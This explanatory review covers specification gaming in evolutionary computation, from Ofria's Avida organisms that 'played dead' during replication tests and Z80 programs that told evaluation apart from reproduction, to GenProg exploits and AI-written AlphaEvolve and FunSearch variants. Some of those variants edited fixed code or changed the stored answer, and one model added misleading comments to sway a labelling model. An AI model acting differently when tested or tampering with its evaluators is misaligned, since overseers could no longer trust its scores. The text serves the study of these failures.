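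(*b* − 2) ÷ 2(*b* − 1),

which is one third for AND and about 0.48 for EQU. For large rewards, then, doing the task about half the time is close to the best that an organism can do.

The model leaves out harmful mutations. If many mutant daughters would have died anyway, removing some of them hurts the variant less, so the true figures are higher than those in the table when the system tests only some births. In the model, the system also removes any organism that does the task in the test, even if its parent could do it too. If the system instead compared each organism's speed with its parent's actual speed in the population, it would remove fewer organisms, and the variant would do even better.

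### Removing fast organisms in real time

Tracking replication rates along each lineage finally solved the problem. The system removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

In the model, if the system removes an organism as soon as it does the task, before it can benefit, only the share 1 − *p* that has not done the task remains. Those organisms replicate no faster than their parent, so the variant's growth figure is 1 − *p*, which is below 1 for any *p* above zero, however large the reward.

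In the version of Avida that Ofria and Wilke describe, an organism that earns a reward doesn't speed up immediately. The software updates the organism's speed, and sets its offspring's, only when the organism divides. The system therefore has the information it needs to act before the extra speed takes effect.

The earlier tests were meant to predict how fast an organism would replicate, but an organism could perform badly in the test and still replicate quickly afterwards. The last fix acted directly on the replication rate in the population, which Ofria wanted to keep constant. An organism that avoided removal by not replicating faster gained no advantage. Getting round the new rule might still have been possible, but Lehman and colleagues describe the fix as successful.

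### The 2005 account

Ofria had told the story long before Lehman and colleagues collected it. A 2005 Discover article by the science writer Carl Zimmer includes a short version, which agrees with the later one about the test, the continued rise in replication rates and the cue the organisms responded to.

Zimmer writes that the organisms stopped processing numbers, while Lehman and colleagues write that they stopped replicating. An organism that halted completely would do both, and Ofria's phrase in Discover, "Let's play dead", suggests that this is what happened. But an organism could also stop processing numbers and keep copying itself without the reward. It would pass the test too, since it would appear no faster than its parent. A repair that removed apparently dead mutants would catch the organisms that halted completely but miss those that kept copying themselves.

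Discover also gives a simpler reason for the experiment, which is that Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting. It quotes him as saying, "I can't get them to stop adapting," and doesn't mention robustness, random inputs, organisms that did a task half the time, or a successful repair. He may not have found the final repair by then, or the article may have left it out.

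### The study behind the experiment, and the missing data

Lehman and colleagues connect the experiment with research that Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Ofria, Richard Lenski and Christoph Adami published in *Nature* in July 2001. The researchers called their result "survival of the flattest", and Caltech used that name when it announced the result at the time. The name comes from picturing replication rate as height on a landscape of possible genomes. A fast but fragile organism sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations lead steeply downhill, while a slower, more robust one sits on a lower but flatter peak.

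The researchers took 40 evolved ancestors and produced two strains from each, one of which evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other. This stage lasted 1,000 generations, according to Ofria and Wilke. In 12 pairs, the strain that evolved at the lower mutation rate ended up replicating more than 1.5 times as fast as its partner. The researchers then had the strains in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower strain won once the mutation rate was high enough.

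This design relied on pairs of strains with very different replication rates and didn't need constant rates. Ofria and Wilke's summary of the study mentions no step that removed fast mutants. Ofria's test was probably a separate attempt at the same question, or an early design that the group did not use in the paper.

The date is uncertain as well. Discover wrote in 2005 that the experiment had taken place "not long ago", which fits poorly with work for a paper published in 2001. Either the experiment was several years old by then, or it was a follow-up, and Lehman and colleagues cite the 2001 paper only to identify the line of research.

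Ofria never published the data. There is no record of how many runs he did, how many produced organisms that evaded the test, how many generations this took or how far replication rates rose. The genomes are missing too, so nobody else can work out which instructions made the organisms stop. The 2020 journal version by Lehman and colleagues tells the story in almost the same words as the 2018 version and adds no figures.

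Ofria and Wilke describe an earlier case of evolved cheating, in which Avida's inputs were only 16 bits long and organisms evolved to guess at random because this was often quicker than doing the computation. Lengthening the inputs to 32 bits solved the problem by raising the number of possible answers from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. In their chapter, Ofria and Wilke don't mention the organisms that stopped replicating during the test, but they warn that not all cheating will be so easy to detect.

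Lehman and colleagues suggest three reasons why such results rarely appear in journals. Researchers tend to regard surprise as too subjective for a scientific paper. The surprising result often has little to do with the question they set out to answer, or interferes with answering it. Papers also usually report only the experiments that eventually worked.

The evidence that the organisms got round Ofria's test is nevertheless fairly good. It comes from the person who ran the experiment, the two accounts are 13 years apart and agree on the central events, and Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as fact-checked. But the collection doesn't show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, and researchers whose tests had simply worked would have had nothing to send. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes.

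## Experiments of 2026: programs that told evaluation apart from reproduction

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that did one thing when the software evaluated them and another when they had a chance to reproduce. Unlike Ofria, who described a related response to a test, this group at Google has published counts and disassembled code for the programs.

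### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a hand-written ancestor. The Google experiment starts from random bytes, building on the finding in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) that self-copying programs can arise from them. The 2024 experiment began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. It used BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck, in which most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the software joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single 128-byte program and split the result in two again. There was no fitness function, and the software never copied a program. But a running program could write over its own bytes or its partner's, and one that happened to write itself over its partner left two copies of itself.

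In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. In another 1,000 runs of 128 epochs each, they took over in only three, so the random starting bytes rarely contained a copier that went on to spread. Even a working copier often disappeared. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a hand-written one, copiers took over within 128 epochs in just 22% of runs. Switching off random mutation made little difference, and the researchers concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

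In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that conclusion. The 2024 study could recognise copiers only once they had taken over, whereas the follow-up tested whether individual programs could copy themselves. On average, the BFF system went through about 5 million programs before the first copier appeared. Drawing every byte at random took 29 million programs, but drawing from a distribution weighted towards useful bytes took only 94,000. Well-tuned random sampling therefore finds copiers faster than interaction does. Copiers still need interaction to spread, because they spread by overwriting other programs. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that joined too many previously separate pieces of code, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

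Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no self-copying programs arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, probably too long to arise by chance. Self-copying programs did arise in machine code for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor that the researchers simulated in software. Cicala and colleagues also used Z80 machine code.

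### Validation and interaction

The 2026 experiment has 524,288 (2^19) programs, each of which starts as 32 random bytes. They occupy 32 niches, which are grids of 128 by 128 cells, and each niche has its own polynomial to compute, such as 2*n*, *n*² or *n*³ + *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials need loops that add repeatedly. In each epoch, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced by a random one. The software then pairs programs up, usually with a neighbour but 5% of the time with a program from anywhere in the population.

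Before a pair can interact, the software validates the first program. It puts the program in the first half of a 64-byte memory and fills the second half with zeros. It then places an input between 0 and 15 in register D, runs the program for at most 512 instructions and reads the answer from register E. The program passes if it gets the right answer for three different inputs.

In an interaction, the partner's code replaces the zeros, and D holds zero instead of an input. The first program runs again, and the contents of the two halves of memory then replace the two programs. Passing validation makes an interaction more likely but doesn't copy the program, so a program that computes its polynomial perfectly but can't copy itself will eventually be overwritten by one that can.

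Over a million epochs, self-copying and arithmetic both evolved and ended up in the same programs. Programs did worse at arithmetic when they also had to carry the copying code. In a control experiment, the software did the copying and programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. On average, over 96% of those runs solved each quadratic task, compared with roughly 50% to 60% when programs had to copy themselves. For the cubic tasks, the figures were 21% to 31% in the control and 4% to 7% with self-copying. A niche counted as solved when at least a tenth of its programs were right for all 16 inputs.

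The chance that an interaction goes ahead depends on the first program's result:

- if it passes validation, 1.0 − *Ck*/*B*
- if it fails, 0.3

Here *k* is the average number of instructions the program ran in the three validation runs, *B* is the limit of 512, and *C* sets the strength of the penalty for running long. Cicala and colleagues call this penalty a metabolic cost and usually set *C* to 0.3. A program that passes in 50 steps has a chance of 1.0 − 0.3 × 50/512, or about 0.97. One that gets the right answers but runs to the limit has a chance of 0.70. The quick program therefore gets to interact about 1.4 times as often.

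| Result of validation | *C* = 0 | *C* = 0.3 | *C* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in 50 steps | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Passes but runs all 512 steps | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fails | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Chance that an interaction goes ahead. At C = 0.7, the highest value tested, a correct program that never stops does no better than one that fails.*

### How the task input became a cue

Programs evolved the obvious way to save steps, which was to stop with the Z80's HALT instruction once the answer was ready. Across 800 runs with penalties from 0 to 0.7, the average number of steps fell as the penalty rose. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every increase in the penalty went with fewer steps.

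A program can halt in this way without distinguishing validation from interaction, as long as it copies itself first. In both phases, one evolved program for 2*n* takes 46 steps to copy its code into the other half of memory, then nine more to do the arithmetic and execute the final HALT. The copying is useless during validation, because the software discards the second half of the memory afterwards. Skipping it would save steps, but a program that always skipped it would have no descendants. To save those steps and still reproduce, a program has to respond to some difference between the two phases.

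Programs could tell evaluation apart from reproduction by reading register D. During validation it holds the task input, which is non-zero in 15 of the 16 possible cases, and during an interaction it always holds zero. Cicala and colleagues put the input there only so that programs could read it. In some runs, programs evolved that reached a HALT only when D was not zero, so they stopped early when the software evaluated them and kept running when they had a partner.

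The disassembled code of one program that computes *n*² contains a neater version. Z80 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. In this program, the two bytes of the block-copy instruction sit inside a longer instruction that loads a number from memory. During validation, the processor reads the longer instruction, treats those two bytes as part of an address and copies nothing. The program then adds D to a register, and the result is zero only if D is zero. In that case, the processor jumps back into the middle of the longer instruction and reads the same two bytes as a block-copy instruction, so the program replicates.

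According to Cicala and colleagues, skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 steps. The *n*² program needs about 26 steps on average, while the program for 2*n*, though simpler, takes 55 because it copies every time.

At the usual penalty, the saving gives a program only 2% to 3% more interactions. Even so, if each program left copies in proportion to its chance of interacting, and the whole population mixed freely, a variant with this advantage would grow from 1% to half of the population in roughly 165 to 240 generations. Variants spread more slowly on a grid where most partners are neighbours, but a million epochs leave plenty of time.

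The cue was imperfect, but its errors did little harm. When a validation input is 0, D is also 0, as it is in an interaction, so the program runs its copying routine needlessly. About 19% of validations include a 0 among their three inputs, and the needless copying takes a few dozen steps in one run. The opposite error, failing to copy when a partner is present, would lose the program a chance to reproduce, but this cue can't cause it because D is always 0 in an interaction.

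### How often it happened

Cicala and colleagues counted the programs that halted conditionally in the final populations of 100 simulations at each of eight penalty values. They took every program that gave the right answer for one randomly chosen input and ran it twice, once with that input in D and once with zero. They recorded whether it halted in both runs, in neither, or in only one.

Programs that halted only with the validation input evolved in a minority of simulations. They became more common as the penalty rose, though the correlation was weak (rank correlation 0.21 across the 800 runs). It is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), and because the researchers set the penalty themselves, it is reasonable to conclude that the penalty caused the increase. Most of the gain in efficiency came from ordinary halting.

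The count probably misses some programs that distinguished the two phases. For about one program in 16, the random input was 0, so the two runs were identical. A program that skipped its copying during validation but reached a HALT in both runs would count as an ordinary halter. Programs could also have used the second half of memory to tell the phases apart, because it contains only zeros in validation and a partner's code in an interaction. Both counting runs used zeros there, so the count would have missed a program that responded to its partner's bytes.

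This isn't circumvention in the sense that Ofria's case was, because the programs didn't get round a rule meant to remove them. A program that failed validation kept its 0.3 chance of interacting, and one that was slow to pass lost some opportunities but was not deleted. Programs that skipped copying still had to compute the polynomial correctly to benefit. Cicala and colleagues had not tried to prevent this outcome either. They had asked how a penalty on validation would affect the reproductive phase, which had no penalty, and this was part of the answer.

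The mechanism is still very similar, because the input numbers were the cue in both experiments. Anyone using the Google validation runs to test for replication would have classed the *n*² program as sterile for 15 of 16 inputs, much as Ofria's software did with his organisms. But the Google experiment had no such test, and the programs gained only the steps they saved. The Google result makes Ofria's account easier to believe, because it shows, in code that can be inspected, that random single-byte changes and programs overwriting one another can produce this kind of dependence on input within 32 bytes.

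### Taking the copying instruction away

The same experiment also tested what happens when a favoured copying method becomes unavailable. The first copiers to dominate used the stack, an area of memory where the processor stores values one after another. The stack here starts at the far end of the partner's half, so each stored value overwrites part of the partner. These programs, which Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push replicators, copy two bytes at a time without a loop and need all 32 of their bytes to do it. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do arithmetic. The replicators had no room for arithmetic themselves, so the number of solved tasks fell.

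Replicators built around LDIR later replaced them. LDIR is a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory once a few registers hold the right values. In Cicala and colleagues' test version, the copying code takes up four bytes and leaves 28 free. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had seen a similar succession in 2024 without tasks. It also happened without tasks in the new experiment, but more slowly.

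Cicala and colleagues tested whether task pressure sped things up only because LDIR existed. They disabled LDIR and two close relatives, LDI and LDDR, but left a fourth instruction, LDD, working. LDD copies one byte and stops, so a program that uses it has to build its own loop. In 100 runs of ten million epochs, ten times the usual length, such loops consistently evolved and replaced the Load–Push programs when there were tasks to solve. Without tasks, the change was extremely slow and did not finish by the end of the runs.

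The comparison is, if anything, biased against the runs with tasks. In those runs, a program that failed its task had only a 0.3 chance of interacting when the software paired it, while programs in the runs without tasks always interacted when paired. Populations with tasks therefore had fewer interactions in which to evolve a new method, but still evolved one sooner.

Two advantages of a shorter copier seem to have driven the change. It leaves room for arithmetic, which helps only if there are tasks, and it is a smaller target for mutation. A random change to one byte of a 32-byte program hits the four-byte LDIR code one time in eight and the 11-byte LDD code about one time in three, while every byte of a Load–Push program matters. Cicala and colleagues mutated programs of each type and checked whether they still copied themselves exactly. After one, four or eight mutations, LDIR programs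 did so most often and Load–Push programs least often.

The researchers disabled LDIR as a control and left LDD working, so this was not a failed attempt to stop replication. It still shows that banning one method is a weak constraint when selection favours the result. Load–Push programs kept replicating throughout, which gave the population time to find a replacement for LDIR. If the ban had left no way to copy, selection would have had nothing to act on. Time alone was not enough, since little changed in ten million epochs without tasks.

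### Other experiments that counted outcomes

The organisms in Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) are small neural networks. In one set-up, each network has 10,761 weights, the numbers that determine its output, and it produces the text of a program. The program copies the network's weights to make a child and changes a few of them at random, so each organism's own code carries out mutation. The program also contains instructions for catching falling blocks, which determine the organism's fitness.

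At the highest of four mutation rates, most of 100 populations died out as damage to the copying code accumulated, but 12 stopped changing. In all 12, nearly every working organism wrote the characters "#0" into the line that altered the weights. In Python, "#" turns the rest of the line into a comment, which the computer ignores. These organisms then copied themselves exactly, and they took over because none of their offspring carried lethal mutations. The organisms' own code had switched off mutation in Hintze's experiment, whereas Ray had set it to zero himself and found that evolution continued.

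Hintze then gave a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, so no lineage got round it in the long run. An organism could have passed by changing one harmless weight in every child, but some populations may have died out before any organism evolved to do this. At the lowest mutation rate, three changes per million weights, only about 3% of children differ from their parent. With 100 children in a generation, roughly one generation in 25 would consist entirely of identical copies, and the population would die out.

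Another of Hintze's experiments failed because of how it chose parents. Each network learned its genome by training, and organisms whose training needed less computation were more likely to become parents. A mutant with damaged settings barely trained its network, so it needed almost no computation, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. Like Ray's empty daughters, the mutant could not found a lasting lineage, even though it scored well for replication speed.

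*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) also gives counts, for searches in which a language model writes the new variants. It reports that three of five scoring programs accepted entries that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling problem, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the exploit's score. Selection spread the exploit much as it would spread any high-scoring variant. But how often such an exploit first appears depends on where new variants come from. A language model's proposals draw on what it has learned about programs, while the changes in the Google experiment came from random bytes and from programs overwriting one another.

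## Evolved solutions that satisfied the score and not the task

When a fitness function determines which candidates reproduce, selection acts only on the score, so a candidate that scores well without doing the task leaves as many offspring as one that gets the same score by doing it. Most of the documented examples come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which also contains Ofria's story of the organisms that stopped replicating when his software tested them.

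### What the collection can support

Lehman and colleagues gathered the stories by writing to the field's mailing lists. They chose 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and the people who had sent them in became co-authors of the paper. Most of the accounts therefore come from someone who was involved in the experiment and was willing to put their name to the account. Lehman and colleagues wanted to replace an oral tradition in which stories picked up errors or disappeared. Ordinary papers were no substitute, because reviewers often penalise authors who describe more than their final, successful experiments. Lehman and colleagues also warn that many of these tricks look obvious in hindsight.

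The collection is good evidence that evolved programs exploit scores in many systems built by different people for different purposes. It can't show how often this happens, because the stories were selected for being surprising. The organisers think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected, and they suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often surprises occur.

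A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has the same bias. It presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new and told by the scientists themselves. One story seems to have changed in the retelling. The sequel credits Ofria's test to the 2001 paper on survival of the flattest, which probably did not use it.

### Scores that measured something else

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to drive their joints. To get them to walk, he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. At first they evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

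Taller towers scored higher because they fell further. A uniform tower that tips over about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height, so a 4-metre tower travels 2 metres, an average of 0.2 metres per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Every increase in height therefore raised the score, whereas a leg is of little use until it moves in roughly the right way.

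Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to fall and settle before he began measuring. The fix seems to have worked, since his creatures later evolved walking and became some of the best-known products of the field. Dharna and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, later produced closely related tricks. The weakness is therefore in the score and doesn't depend on evolution.

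In a similar experiment, Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored creatures on the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some creatures now did almost ten times better. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block that had started lowest, high into the air. Both scores rewarded tall bodies, although Krcah wanted to reward height gained by jumping.

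A set of tests can have the same weakness. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it, and the more tests a variant passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a variant that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught it. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, and few programmers would offer an empty list as a repair.

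Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune had a problem closer to Ofria's when they tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. To stop evolution from building the answers into the networks, they randomly changed which objects were food and which were poison every generation. The high-scoring networks that evolved had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat every second item without identifying anything, using the result of its last choice to keep in step. The problem went away once the researchers randomised the order.

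This is clearly a circumvention, because the experimenters randomised the labels to make learning necessary and the networks did well without learning. As with Ofria's fixed test inputs, the experimenters had randomised one part of the experiment but left a pattern in another.

Other scores left out things that experts take for granted. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that did twice as well as two designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geology as the score. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert found that they were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

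### Interfering with the measurement

In some cases, candidates changed the conditions under which the software scored them. One program-repair experiment compared each candidate's output with a correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and without the correct output to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and to other candidates.

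Selection favours a variant only if it scores higher than its rivals. Deleting the files may have given the candidate an advantage over programs scored earlier, but not over those scored later, which got the same marks without having to inherit the deletion. While the files were missing, good and bad programs scored alike, so selection could not favour either. One program's accident was enough to make the constraint fail completely, without its lineage having to spread.

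In a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, selection clearly did favour the interference. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's class entered programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose outputs could specify squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games, because many opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The advantage went only to the network that made the move, so its offspring could inherit it.

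### A limit that counted the wrong thing

In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to avoid runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs stayed within the limit without ever finishing.

Whether the programs got round the limit depends on what it was for. If the experimenters only wanted to save processor time, the limit worked. If they wanted every test to end, as seems likely, they measured the wrong quantity, and a limit on elapsed time would have stopped the sleeping programs. Lehman and colleagues don't say how a program that never finished could have scored well on the other tests.

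They do report that GenProg's users eventually overcame the empty list, the deleted files and the sleeping programs by changing the fitness function or prohibiting certain behaviour. GenProg then produced properly repaired programs. The word "eventually" suggests that some of the repairs took more than one attempt.

### Faults in simulators

A score can measure the right thing and still mislead if the simulation is wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. It should stop the aircraft quickly without straining the hook, the cable or the pilot.

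Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but almost perfect controllers appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were creating forces too large for the computer to store. A number that exceeds its storage space can wrap round to zero, as a car's mileage counter does, so the simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero. A controller that would have destroyed a real aircraft therefore got a perfect score for gentleness. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find faults in software.

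Cheney and colleagues found a fault in their simulator when they evolved soft-bodied robots. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells, because the researchers assumed that small robots were more stable. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, and in one large step their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots used the added energy to vibrate across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

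| Experiment | Fault in the simulator | What evolved | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, swimming | Errors built up during fast movement | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water | Realistic movement evolved |
| Sims, jumping | Mishandled collisions between corners of the same creature | Creatures that struck themselves and flew into the air | Realistic movement evolved |
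| NERO, a video game | A bug in the game engine | Robots that wiggled up walls | Robots walked round the walls |
| Punch, carbon structures | The energy model allowed atoms to overlap | All the atoms at a single point | The results broke another physical law |

*Other simulator faults described by Lehman and colleagues.*

After the second failure in the carbon experiment, the physicists working with William Punch ended the collaboration. The other three repairs worked, perhaps because each removed a specific bug and high-scoring behaviour that the simulator handled correctly was still possible. In the carbon experiment, the structures with the lowest calculated energies may still have been ones whose energy the model miscalculated.

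Chrabaszcz's experiment with the Atari game Q*bert has its own research paper, so readers can check the anecdote. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks of about 1.7 million parameters to play Atari games. In each round, their software made 798 randomly altered copies of one network and had each play a game. It then combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the network for the next round, giving the best ones the most weight.

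Two exploits emerged. In one, the player repeatedly lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform instead of completing the level. In the other, the player completes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. For an unknown reason, the game doesn't move on to the second level. The platforms blink, and the score climbs to almost a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

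The two accounts differ on the first exploit. According to the anthology, a known bug stops the game from counting the player's death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player does lose a life, but earns enough points for killing the enemy to gain another. On their account, the cause is a badly balanced reward, not a bug. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main point, but it shows that first-hand anecdotes can be wrong about mechanisms.

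The paper also shows that the second exploit was unreliable. When the researchers had the same network play 30 games from slightly different starting positions, 22 ended with low scores. The exploit could easily survive selection despite these failures. If 8 in 30 of the 798 altered copies triggered the bug in each round, about 210 would do so, more than enough to fill all 50 parent places. Nobody repaired the game, since the researchers were testing how high their method could score and reported the bug as a finding.

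### Disabled and missing parts

Some experimenters tried to prevent a behaviour by removing the part that produced it. Ecarlat and colleagues evolved controllers for a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidates by what they do and keeps the best of each kind. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and even to throw it into a basket.

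In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box around. Instead, controllers evolved that pushed the box towards the base of the arm and brought the closed gripper near it. They then swept the gripper quickly across the table and into the box, which forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box almost as it had before. The controller could no longer open the fingers directly, but a hard enough push from outside could still move them. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a repair, but fixing the fingers rigidly in place or removing them would presumably have worked.

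In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen had a similar result by accident. They were evolving networks to guide a simulated robot arm to a target, and after a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn towards distant targets. This was a bug rather than a constraint the experimenters had chosen. The evolved networks got round it by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that the momentum swung the whole robot round. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

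Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a circuit, in real hardware, that produced a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which usually set the timing in such a circuit, to force an unconventional solution. Their software scored each circuit on whether it produced any signal, how close the signal was to the target frequency and how steady it was. Each measurement lasted two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

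According to Dharna and colleagues, one circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby laboratory computers instead of generating its own signal. This earned a good score because the scoring accepted any signal that looked steady for just two milliseconds, as the radio waves did, and the experimenters had wrongly assumed that a signal could come only from the circuit. A simulation would probably have left out the radio waves and so prevented the exploit.

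### Accidents and gradual refinement

These cases differ in how much selection contributed. Feldt's controllers overflowed the force calculation almost from the start, so random variation had produced nearly the whole exploit and selection only had to keep it. The empty list may have arisen the same way, since it is easy to make a program return nothing, and doing so passes the test in full. In such cases, suspiciously early success is a useful warning, as it was for Feldt.

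The falling creatures and the forced gripper depended more on accumulated changes. Each slightly taller creature scored slightly better than its parents. To force the gripper, the arm had to put the box in the right place, approach it and sweep at the right speed. Lehman and colleagues don't record the intermediate stages, but MAP-Elites could have kept many of them, because it saves controllers that move the box to new places even if they do nothing else of interest. A check on the first few generations would catch an exploit like Feldt's but could miss one that develops gradually.

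### Searches in which a language model writes the variants

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the variants in evolutionary searches. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve prompts a model with some of the higher-scoring programs so far to produce improved versions, which an evaluator then runs and scores. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems and found new or better constructions for several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up. One cause was evaluators that checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must be positive throughout an interval but the evaluator checks it only in steps of one hundredth, a candidate can pass even though it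 is negative between those points.

Some of these exploits look like accidents that selection kept. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for ways to save memory in language models. A model stores data about the text it has already processed, and the evolved programs had to choose which entries to keep when there was room for only some. In two of four early runs, the best program scored 95.6, the same as keeping every entry, because it did keep every entry. It lacked the last few characters of code, which should have cut the list to the permitted length, and the evaluator did not check the length.

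The researchers restored the missing code and added the check, but in a later run a program got a high score by changing code that was supposed to stay fixed. The search software had markers for such code but did not enforce them when the model submitted its changes as edits, and the standard prompt did not mention them. The researchers threw that program out and reported an earlier one from the same run.

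Other exploits are harder to attribute to chance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, quotes a user whose search produced a new type of list that defined "length" differently. A language model can write such code, so this example shows less about what selection can do by itself than the missing characters do. The study describes exploits of this general kind as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. Before a search began, a second AI agent reviewed the set-up for known loopholes. It was good at spotting the common ones, but others still often emerged during the search.

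FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, produced an exploit similar to the deletion of the target files. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that an evolved program had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Novikov thinks searches over executable code are particularly prone to such exploits, because a running program can affect the system that scores it.

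In two of the sequel's other cases, the evaluator was a trained model. One was Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, so that its developers could find weaknesses. The score was a second model's estimate of how likely each answer was to be unsafe. Some of the evolved prompts were so unlike ordinary text that the second model classified harmless answers as unsafe, and the collection filled up with useless prompts. The researchers replaced the numerical score with a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to exploit.

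The other case, ACES, was a system for generating varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required, so that the system could keep examples of every combination of skills. In a test starting from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described simple code as requiring advanced skills unrelated to it. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, and most of the categories filled with puzzles that did not belong there. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

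## How blind variation and selection find the gap in a rule

When Ofria's software removed every organism that measured as fast, it left behind organisms that were fast but measured as slow. We can use population arithmetic to work out why such a rule tends to have this effect, roughly how long it should take, and what can prevent it.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to divide any evolutionary change into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in essentially this form:

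Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any trait with a numerical value, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from parents to offspring. A parent's fitness, *w*, is the number of offspring it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages. It measures the change due to selection, and is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The other term is the fitness-weighted average of Δ*z*, the difference between a parent and its own offspring. It covers all other causes of change, such as mutations that tend to weaken a trait as it passes down a lineage.

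The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is always true but predicts nothing by itself. Some critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone who doesn't know the aim of football needs to hear. Similarly, the equation can show what a rule selects for once we know how many offspring each type leaves.

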